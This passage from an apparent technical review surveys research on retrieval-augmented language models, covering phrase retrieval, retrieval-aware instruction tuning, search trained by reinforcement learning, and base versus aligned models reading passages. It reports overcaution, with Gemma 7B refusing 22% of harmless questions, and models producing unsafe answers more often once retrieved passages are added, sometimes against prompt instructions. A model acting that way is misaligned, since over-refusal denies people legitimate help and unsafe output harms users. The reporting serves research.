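| GPT-2, untuned | 22.67 | 30.27 | 24.52 | 27.96 |
| GPT-2, tuned | 23.47 | 29.73 | 23.92 | 28.33 |
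| CoG | 35.47 | 34.11 | 27.24 | 29.07 |
| Phrase retrieval | 36.27 | 34.27 | 28.27 | 29.44 |
| Phrase retrieval, phrases switched off | 23.73 | 28.63 | 22.51 | 27.42 |

The increase on OpenbookQA, from 23.47% to 36.27%, is far too large to be chance, and it disappears when the model can't use phrases. It was about as large when the researchers trained all the models from random weights. But the starting score is below the 25% that guessing would get on OpenbookQA's four-option questions. Geng and colleagues measured 57% for an ordinary Llama 2 7B, although they scored the answers differently. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, the gain was about one point. Direct phrase retrieval was also barely ahead of CoG, so most of the benefit seems to come from having phrases at all.

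The test setup favours phrases because Cao and colleagues removed questions whose options were all single words, where multi-word phrases would have helped less. An option may also gain probability partly because its exact wording occurs in Wikipedia. In one medical example, though, the retrieved phrase was clearly relevant. The question described a patient without friends who spent most of her time reading, and the phrase "Schizoid personality disorder" came from a passage about people with little interest in social relationships.

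### A misleading baseline

Cao and colleagues tested each model's writing by giving it 128 tokens of a document from a varied test collection and having it write 128 more.

| Model | MAUVE | Diversity | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untuned | 69.68 | 83.14 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, tuned | 42.61 | 78.72 | 1.00 |
| kNN-LM | 13.07 | 88.10 | 6.29 |
| RETRO | 62.39 | 80.96 | 1.51 |
| CoG | 52.27 | 55.04 | 4.40 |
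| Phrase retrieval | 81.58 | 76.26 | 1.29 |

Diversity scores are higher when a text repeats itself less. In the main comparison, phrase retrieval scored 81.58 and tuned GPT-2 scored 42.61, a gap of 39 points. But GPT-2 scored 69.68 before tuning, so tuning made it much more repetitive. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues attribute much of the drop to formatting. The tuned model often wrote "References" or "External Links" followed by a list, as at the end of a Wikipedia article. Such lists appeared in 26.77% of its outputs, and it scored 60.23 when those outputs were excluded. Phrase retrieval's lead of about 12 points over the untuned model is a fairer estimate of the improvement.

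Human judges also rated phrase retrieval modestly higher than untuned GPT-2. They scored 100 samples on a scale of 1 to 4, and gave phrase retrieval 2.70 for coherence and 2.67 for informativeness, compared with 2.33 and 2.35 for GPT-2. The two models scored nearly the same on fluency and grammar.

The copied phrases may not explain most of this improvement. When Cao and colleagues stopped the model from copying phrases, its text still had a high MAUVE score, though its facts were less accurate. They conclude that learning to retrieve phrases had also improved its choice of single tokens. Writing quality also depended heavily on the training targets. With the grammar-based targets alone, the MAUVE score was 7.86. One round of self-reinforcement raised it to 64.49 and a second to 81.58. The multiple-choice scores hardly changed, so a model could evidently be good at ranking answers and still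 write very badly.

These figures are hard to compare with those from other experiments. GPT-2 tuned on WikiText-103 scores 23.43 in Lan and colleagues' test but 77.3 in Wang and colleagues' test, which used longer prefixes and different settings. Liu and colleagues could not include direct phrase retrieval in their comparison because its developers had not released any code.

### Does a larger library help?

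In principle, adding documents can improve a phrase model without further training. Lan and colleagues replaced CoG's WikiText-103 collection with a much larger part of Wikipedia, over 3 billion words. The MAUVE score rose from 26.14 to 26.97 when the model sampled its phrases, but fell from 26.01 to 24.68 when it always chose the top-ranked phrase. Cao and colleagues tripled their index by restoring phrases they had filtered out. The TruthfulQA score rose from 34.27% to 39.59%, while the ARC-Challenge score fell by about a point. An index of only 3 million medical phrases gave slightly better results on medical questions than the full Wikipedia index.

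In a small experiment, enlarging a phrase library drawn from a different corpus than the model's training data clearly did harm. In *Kathleen Writes*, Fountzoulas (2026) inserted phrases into the output of a model with about 3 million weights and measured how far the text was from human writing on nine statistics, such as repetition and variety of vocabulary. Human text scores 1.0, and higher scores are worse. Phrases from the model's own training corpus improved the score from 1.515 to 1.135. With libraries from a different corpus, the score worsened from 1.17 to 1.37 as the library grew to 83 million words, but was still better than the 1.49 without phrases.

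Library size was not the main cause. With libraries of 2 million words, the model scored 1.181 using its own corpus and 1.460 using the foreign one, about the same as with no library. An ordinary transformer of similar size showed the same pattern. One of the nine statistics counts three-word sequences that never occur in a reference corpus, and copying from the model's own corpus may lower that count almost automatically. The score also ignores whether the text is true. Still, the result suggests that a very small model can't fit unfamiliar phrases into its own writing. CoG and Cao and colleagues' model are at least about 40 times as large, and may be large enough to do this.

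### Tests without requests

Neither Lan and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues gave their phrase models open instructions, and their comparison models were also unaligned. MAUVE even rewards the behaviour that alignment is meant to change, because the most human-like continuation of a request may be another request, like the one GPT-3 wrote after the moon-landing prompt.

Liu and colleagues used a task somewhat closer to a request. They gave TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, three documents and one worked example, and asked it to answer factual questions with citations. Each phrase in their model's vocabulary was labeled with the number of its source document, so copying a phrase also produced a citation. The share of exactly correct short answers rose from 6.0% to 8.9%, but it was 8.8% with the phrases switched off, so that gain probably came from the extra training on Wikipedia.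 The phrases did improve the citations, with precision rising from 1.5% to 29.3% and recall from 0.6% to 9.8%.

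## Can models that read retrieved passages be instruction-tuned?

Several research teams have instruction-tuned models that read retrieved passages, and the standard methods work. These models still generate every token themselves, so the training losses for ordinary models apply unchanged. It is harder to teach them to use good passages, ignore bad ones and still do everything the user asked.

### Attaching passages to the training examples

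The simplest approach is to put retrieved passages in the prompt during training as well as when the model is used. In *RA-DIT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this and then trained the retriever to suit the model. They started with Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, and DRAGON+, an existing search encoder. Their datastore held 399 million passages from Wikipedia and the wider web.

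The first step was to tune the language model on 20 datasets covering dialogue, questions, reading comprehension, summaries and written-out reasoning. For each question that made sense on its own, the software retrieved several passages and made a separate copy of the example for each, with the passage placed before the request. The loss covered only the response, as in ordinary instruction tuning. Some passages were irrelevant, but the correct response stayed the same, so the model also had to learn when to rely on its own knowledge. One dataset instead paired unanswerable questions with the response "I don't know". The tuned model tended to give this response when the retriever returned a wrong passage, even though it may sometimes have been able to answer without the passage.

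In use, the model reads each passage in a separate copy of the prompt, and the software averages the resulting probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid c \circ x)\; p_R(c \mid x), \qquad p_R(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{s(x,c')}}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of retrieved passages, $c \circ x$ is a passage followed by the request, and *s* is the inner product of the passage and request vectors. REALM uses the same kind of average. Suppose the retriever gives an article about Toronto a weight of 0.6 and one about Ottawa 0.4. If the model gives the answer "Toronto" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second, the weighted average is 0.62.

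The second step trains the retriever to prefer passages that make the right answer more likely. For a request *x* with a known answer *y*, the target weight of each passage is

$$p_{\text{target}}(c \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp\big(p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid c \circ x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid c' \circ x)/\tau\big)}$$

The constant τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best passage. With τ = 0.5, the targets in the example are 0.8 and 0.2, and a retriever that matched them would raise the probability of "Toronto" to 0.76. Training reduces the KL divergence between the retriever's weights and these targets. Lin and colleagues trained only the query encoder, because training the passage encoder as well lowered the scores. Keeping the passage encoder fixed also avoided recomputing the vectors of 399 million passages.

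On ten tasks that depend on knowledge, LLaMA scored 22.8 on average with no examples in the prompt. Adding passages from the original retriever raised this to 43.1, and both steps of training raised it to 50.5. With five worked examples in the prompt, the corresponding scores were 45.0, 52.7 and 55.2, and two of the ten tasks accounted for most of the increase from 52.7 to 55.2. The trained model also beat the base model on seven of eight commonsense tests without retrieval, so the training did not make it dependent on passages.

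Lin and colleagues also compared their first step with ordinary instruction tuning on the same tasks. The table gives average scores on six tasks. Any retrieved passages came from the original retriever.

| Tuning of LLaMA 65B | No passages, no examples | Ten passages, no examples | Ten passages, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 44.3 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24.9 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
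| Instruction tuning with passages | 29.0 | 51.0 | 55.8 |

With ten passages and no examples in the prompt, tuning with passages added 6.7 points, and ordinary tuning added about half as much. But with five examples, the untuned model did best. So on these tasks, tuning mostly taught the model what it could have learned from five examples. Examples in the prompt had helped GPT-3 in much the same way.

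### Deciding when a passage is needed

RA-DIT retrieves passages for every request, even when they are no use, such as when a user asks for a story about their own childhood. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a model to decide when to search and to assess what it found. It added special tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary that let the model trigger a search, mark a passage as relevant or irrelevant, indicate how well the passage supports the sentence it generated, and rate its answer's usefulness from 1 to 5.

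To put these tokens in the right places in the training data, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label several thousand examples of each kind of judgement, then trained a second copy of Llama 2 to imitate the labels. They used this critic to add tokens and retrieved passages to 150,000 instruction examples. They then trained the main model on these examples with the ordinary next-token loss, excluding the retrieved text from the loss. The critic resembles a reward model, but it is used only before the main training starts, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

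When the model calls for a search, it writes a candidate sentence for each passage, and the software scores the candidates:

$$\text{score} = p(\text{sentence}) + s_{\text{relevant}} + s_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{useful}}$$

Each *s* is the share of probability that the model gives to the best rating of that kind. Suppose one candidate sentence has a probability of 0.5 and a support score of 0.2, and another has a probability of 0.3 and a support score of 0.9. If both score 0.9 for relevance and 0.8 for usefulness, the totals are 2.0 and 2.5, so the software chooses the better-supported sentence. An operator can change the weights without retraining the model. Giving support more weight made the citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

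The most informative comparison for Self-RAG is a copy of Llama 2 7B trained on the same instruction data without the passages or special tokens, and given passages only during the test. On rare facts from PopQA, Self-RAG scored 54.9 and the copy scored 48.7. On checking claims about public health, they scored 72.4 and 64.3. Self-RAG was no more correct on questions that need long answers, but 66.9% of its citations supported the text, compared with 5.0% of the copy's. The copy was not trained to cite passages, which probably explains much of that gap. Some of Self-RAG's lead also comes from choosing among several candidates, since its PopQA score dropped sharply when it could use only the top passage.

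Self-RAG kept improving as the number of training examples rose from 5,000 to 150,000, while the version without passages gained little beyond 50,000. Learning to use passages well therefore seems to take more examples than learning to answer in the right style.

### Following the rest of the instruction

A user who asks for the capital of Ontario may also want the answer in French and in fewer than 20 words. Tests like PopQA don't measure whether a model follows such constraints. *Toward General Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this, called FollowRAG. It has about 2,800 requests, each with retrieved passages, a factual question and one to four constraints on the response. A program checks the constraints, and GPT-4o grades the answer to the question.

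Dong and colleagues also developed VIF-RAG, a method for generating training data. One person wrote 60 simple instructions about format, style, content or wording. Software combined them into harder ones, and GPT-4 Turbo reworded them and removed contradictory combinations. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote small programs to check whether a response obeyed each instruction, and test cases for the programs. The software kept an instruction only if the programs and test cases mostly agreed. It then added the instructions to questions with retrieved passages and to ordinary chat requests, had GPT-4 Turbo write responses, and used the programs to discard the responses that failed. This produced more than 100,000 examples.

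The table gives the constraint score followed by the answer score. "Ordinary tuning" used real chats and four sets of factual questions.

| Model | Base | Ordinary tuning | With VIF-RAG data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.8 / 29.0 | 19.3 / 58.3 | 47.4 / 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2 / 13.0 | 15.0 / 64.6 | 42.2 / 64.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 28.2 / 36.5 | 14.7 / 54.9 | 36.2 / 56.1 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 32.0 / 41.9 | 19.8 / 56.1 | 39.2 / 58.1 |

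Ordinary tuning improved every model's answers but made three of the four worse at following constraints. The factual questions in the training data probably taught the models to give a bare answer and ignore the rest of the request. Some of the base models' successes may also have been accidental, since a rambling response can meet a minimum length. Tuning on VIF-RAG data raised the constraint scores by about 20 points or more, and answer quality stayed about the same.

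Adding a single passage to the prompt also lowered the ordinarily tuned models' constraint scores by more than 6%, while models trained with VIF-RAG data lost less than 3% and stayed fairly stable with up to ten passages. This is good evidence that a model can learn to follow detailed instructions while reading retrieved text. However, the training questions came from the same four collections as the test questions, and most of the constraints in both were kinds that a program can check. The results are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar requests, such as asking for a tactful summary of conflicting passages.

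### Retrieval inside the network

RETRO is a harder case for alignment because it feeds retrieved text into its hidden layers through a separate encoder. It searches the datastore with each finished chunk of 64 tokens and uses the results while writing the next chunk. An extra step called *cross-attention* brings them in. At each position, the network compares its vector with those of the retrieved tokens, takes an average weighted towards the best matches, and adds the result to its calculation. It can't use passages retrieved with the chunk it is still predicting, because that search would reveal the tokens it has to predict.

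This design is awkward for short requests. A question about Ontario's capital is much shorter than 64 tokens, so the model would finish answering before it had a complete chunk to search with. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) solved this by adding blank tokens in front of the question to fill the chunk. They also built RETRO++, a variant that puts the best passage in the prompt and sends the others through the encoder. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, RETRO++ answered 54.1% of questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for their version of RETRO.

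They then tuned the 9.5-billion-parameter RETRO++ and a similar plain model on 128,000 general instruction examples, and tested both on Natural Questions without worked examples. The plain model received the retrieved passages in its prompt.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model with passages | 24.43 | 29.75 |
| RETRO++ | 25.93 | 31.16 |

Both models gained just over five points, so pretraining with retrieval did not stop RETRO++ from benefiting from instruction tuning. Its lead of about 1.5 points hardly changed. But this is only one benchmark, and it requires answers to match the reference exactly, so some of each gain may come from learning to give short answers.

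Wang, Ping and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment in *InstructRetro*. They took a plain model with 43 billion weights, pretrained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens while it retrieved from a datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens. The encoder and cross-attention layers brought it to 48 billion weights. They trained a second copy of the plain model on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval, then instruction-tuned both models in the same way.

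The instruction examples had no retrieved passages, and the researchers expected a search of the pretraining text to return poor ones, so they switched the encoder off during instruction tuning. In the tests, both models had relevant passages in the prompt, and the researchers tried InstructRetro with its encoder on and off.

| Benchmark | Plain model | InstructRetro, encoder off | InstructRetro, encoder on |
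|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NewsQA (questions on news articles) | 52.4 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on stories) | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| doc2dial (dialogue about documents) | 32.9 | 35.7 | 36.0 |

InstructRetro did better than the plain model, but its encoder made almost no difference, so the benefit must have been in the main network's weights. Both models had seen the same text, so the most likely explanation, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is that pretraining with retrieval made the network better at using information from its context. This is a little surprising, because the retrieved text reached the network through cross-attention during pretraining but through the prompt in the tests. The improvement was largest on questions about a supplied text and very small on trivia, which also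 suggests that reading improved more than recall.

The transfer depended on Wang and colleagues letting all the weights change during pretraining with retrieval, so that what the network learned from retrieval remained after they removed the encoder. When RETRO's original developers added retrieval to a finished model, they kept the main network's weights fixed, so removing the encoder would have restored the plain model.

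The encoder had little opportunity to improve the results, so the experiment does not show that it is useless. The network had learned to follow instructions without it, and the test prompts already contained the best passages. The experiment also does not show whether instruction tuning works through cross-attention, since no instruction example passed through the encoder. Wang and colleagues leave instruction tuning with the encoder for future work.

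### Learning to search by trial and error

The models above learn from example responses. Since 2025, much of the research has turned to reinforcement learning for models that write their own search queries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) explains that most earlier systems of this kind relied on careful prompts or on examples of good searches to imitate. Collecting such examples takes much more work than checking a final answer.

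*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models this way. The model is prompted to reason first and to put any query between special markers. When the software finds a query, it pauses the model, adds the three best Wikipedia passages to the text, and then resumes generation. The model can take up to four such steps. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

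One question was where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained to reason without search guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The search model looked up the perfume, found it was Britney Spears's, looked up her birthplace and answered "McComb, Mississippi".

As in K2-Horizon's search training, the loss skips the retrieved text. Leaving out the limits on the size of each update and the KL penalty, the loss is

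$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t} \sum_t I_t\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage, and $I_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. Without $I_t$, a correct answer would also train the model to reproduce the Wikipedia passages it had read. Leaving retrieved tokens out of the loss raised the average score of the 7-billion-weight model on seven sets of factual questions from 34.3 to 43.1. By comparison, an aligned model of the same size scored 30.4 with a single search, and reinforcement learning without search reached 27.6.

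A reward for the final answer alone gives the model little information about its individual searches. If a good first query is followed by a bad second one and the answer is wrong, both queries count as failures. According to *ReSeek* (2025), researchers have therefore moved towards rewarding intermediate steps and training models to correct themselves during a search. *SubSearch* (2026) describes other variations, including IKEA, which trains a model to search only when it lacks the knowledge, and ZeroSearch, which replaces the search engine with a model that writes the documents.

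Long searches also fill the prompt with passages, many of them irrelevant. *MemSearcher* (Yuan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) had the model keep short notes and rewrite them after every search, so that it no longer had to reread everything it had found. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 48.9 on the same seven sets of questions, compared with 25.8 before reinforcement learning. It was already aligned when it got the lower score, so general instruction alignment had not taught it to search and take notes well.

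### Starting from a base model or an aligned one

Search-R1, by Jin and colleagues, is one of the few direct tests of whether instruction alignment helps a model learn to use retrieval, because it runs the same reinforcement learning on base models and their aligned versions. It tests two algorithms, PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward, and GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, much like the method used for Olmo 3. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

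| Model size | Algorithm | Base model at the start | Aligned model at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | PPO | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| 7 billion | PPO | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| 14 billion | PPO | 47.9 | 43.3 |

The aligned models started with higher rewards and learned faster, but the base models reached similar rewards by the end of training. Neither starting point was consistently better on the test questions. At 7 billion weights, the base model scored 4.6 points higher than the aligned one with PPO and 4.6 points lower with GRPO. Changing the number of attempts that GRPO compares from five to one raised the 7-billion-weight base model's score from 35.0 to 41.0, so differences of four or five points are weak evidence about alignment. The difference was even smaller with AutoRefine, a later method in Yuan and colleagues' comparison,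 where the 3-billion-weight base model scored 40.5 and the aligned one 39.6.

A base model can therefore learn to search and answer questions without first having general instruction alignment. This does not make it a general assistant. Its training used one prompt format and rewarded only short factual answers, so it was not trained to write a letter or refuse a harmful request.

Later projects often start from aligned models anyway. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026), for example, uses aligned Qwen and Llama models throughout and treats Search-R1 as a baseline, as does *What Broke & Why*.

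Examples of good searches may help more than general alignment. *VGR-Searcher* (2026) tests models on questions that involve both images and web searches. Reinforcement learning alone raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.3% to 58.1%. Training the model to imitate a teacher's searches before reinforcement learning raised it to 68.9%. Imitation alone beat reinforcement learning alone on nine of ten benchmarks. The study calls its starting point a base model, but the model may well have had some instruction alignment already, since it answered nearly half of the questions before any of this training. If so, the 10.8 points gained by adding imitation came from practice at this particular kind of search.

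## Does instruction tuning help or harm the use of retrieved passages?

Many RAG systems put retrieved passages in the prompt of an ordinary aligned model that has had no special training with retrieval. Small aligned models have often done worse than their base versions on factual questions, even though an aligned model should handle such a prompt better, since it is an instruction with some text attached.

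### Base models against their aligned versions

*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their aligned versions. The comparison used 2,889 questions from Natural Questions and 11,313 from TriviaQA, with one to ten retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. Each model was prompted to extract the answer from the passages, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. A response counted as correct if it included one of the reference answers.

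The base models did 20% better on average than their aligned versions. Without their chat templates, the aligned models still trailed on both sets of questions, except for Mistral, whose aligned version was 2.5 points ahead on Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA. In the test without passages, the models had to answer from their weights, or reply "NO-RES" if they couldn't.

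| Model | Base, no passages | Aligned, no passages | Base, ten passages | Aligned, ten passages | Aligned with chat template, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55.6 | 37.3 | 63.9 | 49.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4 | 25.5 | 65.1 | 58.6 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 47.2 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 58.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 41.1 | 27.8 | 48.2 | 39.3 | – |

Without passages, the base models already scored well above the aligned models. Adding ten passages raised the base models' scores by 5 to 8 points and those of the aligned models without templates by 11 points or more. On Natural Questions, however, only two of the four aligned models gained more than their base versions. These results are therefore weak evidence that alignment makes a model worse at reading passages.

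The base models also got credit for answers that the prompt had ruled out. With a single passage, base Llama 2 answered 55.9% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, although the passage contained the answer to only 39.2%. It must therefore have answered at least 16.7% of the questions from its weights, when it should have replied "NO-RES". The aligned version gave this reply more often, but still in only 30% of the cases that called for it.

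Cuconasu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and trustworthiness. Someone playing a quiz would prefer the base model, but a company whose staff search its manuals may prefer a model that declines when the manuals don't contain the answer. With ten passages, aligned Llama 2 trailed its base version by 14.9 points on TriviaQA and 10.4 on Natural Questions. Without the "NO-RES" instruction, those gaps shrank to 6.6 and 3.5 points. The other models' gaps on TriviaQA changed by less than two points, so declining explains only part of the difference. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the prompt always contained the right passage, and aligned models did slightly better than base models.

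The chat template, which people normally use with an aligned model, lowered most scores further. It made the models wordy, with openings such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is". Responses to Natural Questions were limited to 15 tokens, so such an opening could use up most of the response. But the limit can't be the only problem, because Llama 2 with the template still scored below 13% on these questions with another prompt that allowed 200 tokens and also asked for supporting evidence.

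Cuconasu and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the experiment. They tested no model with more than 8 billion weights, and they compressed the weights to 4 bits each, which may have affected the two versions of a model differently. They also scored answers by matching strings, which penalises correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

Results from larger models are mixed. In the RA-DIT experiments, ordinary instruction tuning helped the 65-billion-weight LLaMA answer from passages, but not when the prompt also contained five examples. That tuning was much simpler than the alignment of current chatbots. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) covers more recent models with at least 70 billion weights, but on mathematics without retrieval. With 20 attempts at each GSM8K problem, base Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% and its aligned version solved 91.5%.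 Allowing 20 attempts favours a model with more varied output, so this is weak evidence about a RAG system that answers once.

Any advantage from alignment may also disappear with further training. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) reports that an aligned model was ahead early in training on search tasks, but the base model later caught up or overtook it. Search-R1's base models also caught up.

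### Less attention to the user's text

Answering factual questions can involve both reading and recall. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a test that depends almost entirely on reading, asking models to find a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Among eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, most of the aligned versions made more errors than their base models.

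Removing the chat template reversed much of the decline. Llama 2 13B Chat recovered 92.1% of the hidden sentence's keywords with its template and 95.8% without it. The model could evidently still find the sentence, but was less likely to when the template marked the text as coming from the user.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. These weights sum to one, so more attention to some tokens means less to others. In the parts of the network they examined, the template shifted attention from the user's text towards the model's own response.

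They suspect that models learn this from instruction data in which the user's text is often unnecessary. If a training example pairs an article about Toronto with a question about Ontario's capital, a model that already knows the answer can produce it without reading the article. To find examples that do depend on the user's text, they gave each response *Y* the score

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{h} \sum_{x \in X} \text{Att}_h(y, x)$$

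Here *X* is everything the user has written so far, and $\text{Att}_h(y,x)$ is the attention from response token *y* to user token *x* in attention head *h*, one of several units in a layer that each compute their own weights. For each response token, the score takes the largest share of attention that any head gives to the user's text, then averages these shares over the response. At a threshold of 0.6, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, counted as dependent on the user's text, compared with 18% and 23% in two other datasets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is only a rough measure of what a model uses.

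To fix this, they added a special token to these instructions during tuning and to every prompt during testing. For Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT, this raised keyword recovery from 33.8% to 70.1% and the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, from 76.8 to 79.1. However, GPT-4's rating of its chat responses fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. With another dataset the chat rating rose, so the effect on chat quality depends on the data. Most of the gains in reading comprehension were below three points.

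### Passages that contradict the weights

A more serious problem arises when the passage and the model's weights support different answers, for example when a passage newer than the model reports that a company has moved its headquarters. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tracked how often models follow such passages during instruction tuning. The study tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common datasets and tested them with passages containing invented facts.

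In every setting, the models at first followed the passages more often, then less often as training continued. With Llama 2 and one of the datasets, the rate rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, kept rising long after the decline began, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. It also extended beyond factual questions: when asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", the tuned models increasingly completed the familiar proverb instead.

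Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline by changing the training data. The decline on questions about capitals persisted when they removed examples that mentioned countries or capitals, so learning facts that contradicted the test does not fully explain it. It also persisted when they kept only examples that came with a context. But it almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of the examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the context.

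These easy examples do harm because they can come to dominate later in training. Suppose one training passage mentions that Einstein loved playing the violin, and another mentions that an unknown person called Emmy did. The fact about Einstein may already be stored in the model's parameters, but the model can learn about Emmy only from the passage. Each example pushes up the score of its correct answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the answer's current probability. If *p* starts at 0.1 for Emmy and 0.6 for Einstein, the values of 1 − *p* are 0.9 and 0.4, so Emmy's example dominates and the model learns to use the passage. Once the probabilities reach 0.95 and 0.8, the values are 0.05 and 0.2. Einstein's example now dominates, and the model can reduce its loss further by relying on facts stored in its parameters.

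Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with a single layer. They measured its preference for the passage's answer *c* over the memorised answer *a* by

$$M = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + P(a)}$$

and showed that, under certain assumptions, *M* rises after the first training step and falls after the second. The proof doesn't extend to full-sized models, but attention to the context in Llama 2 also rose and then fell during tuning.

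None of their remedies worked well across the board:

- Filtering out the easy examples kept the models reading, but lowered their scores on standard benchmarks.
- Adding examples with false passages, equal to 10% of the original dataset, helped with invented biographies but not with altered proverbs. It also reduced accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%.
- Training only the weights that control attention helped on one of the three tests, and could lower benchmark scores.

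More recent models also resist false statements more after alignment, but the effect is much smaller when the statement comes with supporting detail. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and aligned versions of three models with 3 or 4 billion weights. Given a single false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", the base models followed it 65% to 87% of the time and the aligned ones 22% to 37%. When the same claim came in a longer passage with supporting detail, the base models followed it at least 98% of the time and the aligned ones 88% to 99%. Retrieved passages usually look more like the longer version, so the effect on an ordinary RAG system may be small. However, the researchers tested the models without chat templates, and this could have hidden some of the effect.

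It is also debatable whether resistance to a passage is a fault. A model is unreliable if it ignores a correct update, but also if it repeats every false claim in its prompt. These experiments use false passages to make it easy to tell where an answer came from, so a high score for following the passage is desirable only if the datastore is trustworthy.

Developers can do a lot to make a model follow a retrieved passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares several methods on questions with altered passages. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the passage's answer 49.0% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 67.4% with a specially worded one and 76.7% after preference training for faithfulness to the passage. A new method, which detects conflicts inside the network and trains the model to attend to them, reached 91.7%. But the preference training made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B, so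 a method that works for one model may fail for another.

Training for faithfulness can have drawbacks. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that tuning an aligned 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that training with passages also makes a model rely less on knowledge stored in its weights. This can be a problem when retrieval fails. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), tuning Qwen3 models with more context raised accuracy when the test passages supported the right answer, but generally lowered it when the passages were missing or wrong.

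The lower accuracy of the aligned models in Cuconasu and colleagues' study probably had more to do with declining to answer, response format and weaker recall than with greater reliance on knowledge stored in the weights. Such reliance should have helped the aligned models when the passages lacked the answer, but in those cases aligned Llama 2 recalled the right answer less often than the base model.

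### Do refusals hold when passages are present?

Alignment also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with examples that contain no retrieved text. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether these refusals carry over to RAG. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia, and had a safety classifier judge the responses. Eight of the models gave unsafe responses markedly more often when given the paragraphs.

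The researchers also classified the passages and found that 94.7% of the sets contained no harmful answer to the question. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for six of the models.

| Model | No passages | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
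| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Unsafe passages were rare, though they made unsafe responses much more likely. About 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses came with passages that the researchers had classified as safe. Sometimes the models used harmless information for harmful purposes, and sometimes they added information from their own weights, although the prompt told them to use only the passages. An and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to refuse direct questions, and that the refusals didn't carry over to summarising sources because the task was too different. Zephyr had little safety training to begin with, and it was about as unsafe with safe passages as with none.

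A low rate of unsafe responses can also be misleading. Gemma 7B seemed barely affected by the passages, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. It was apparently bad at using passages for any purpose.

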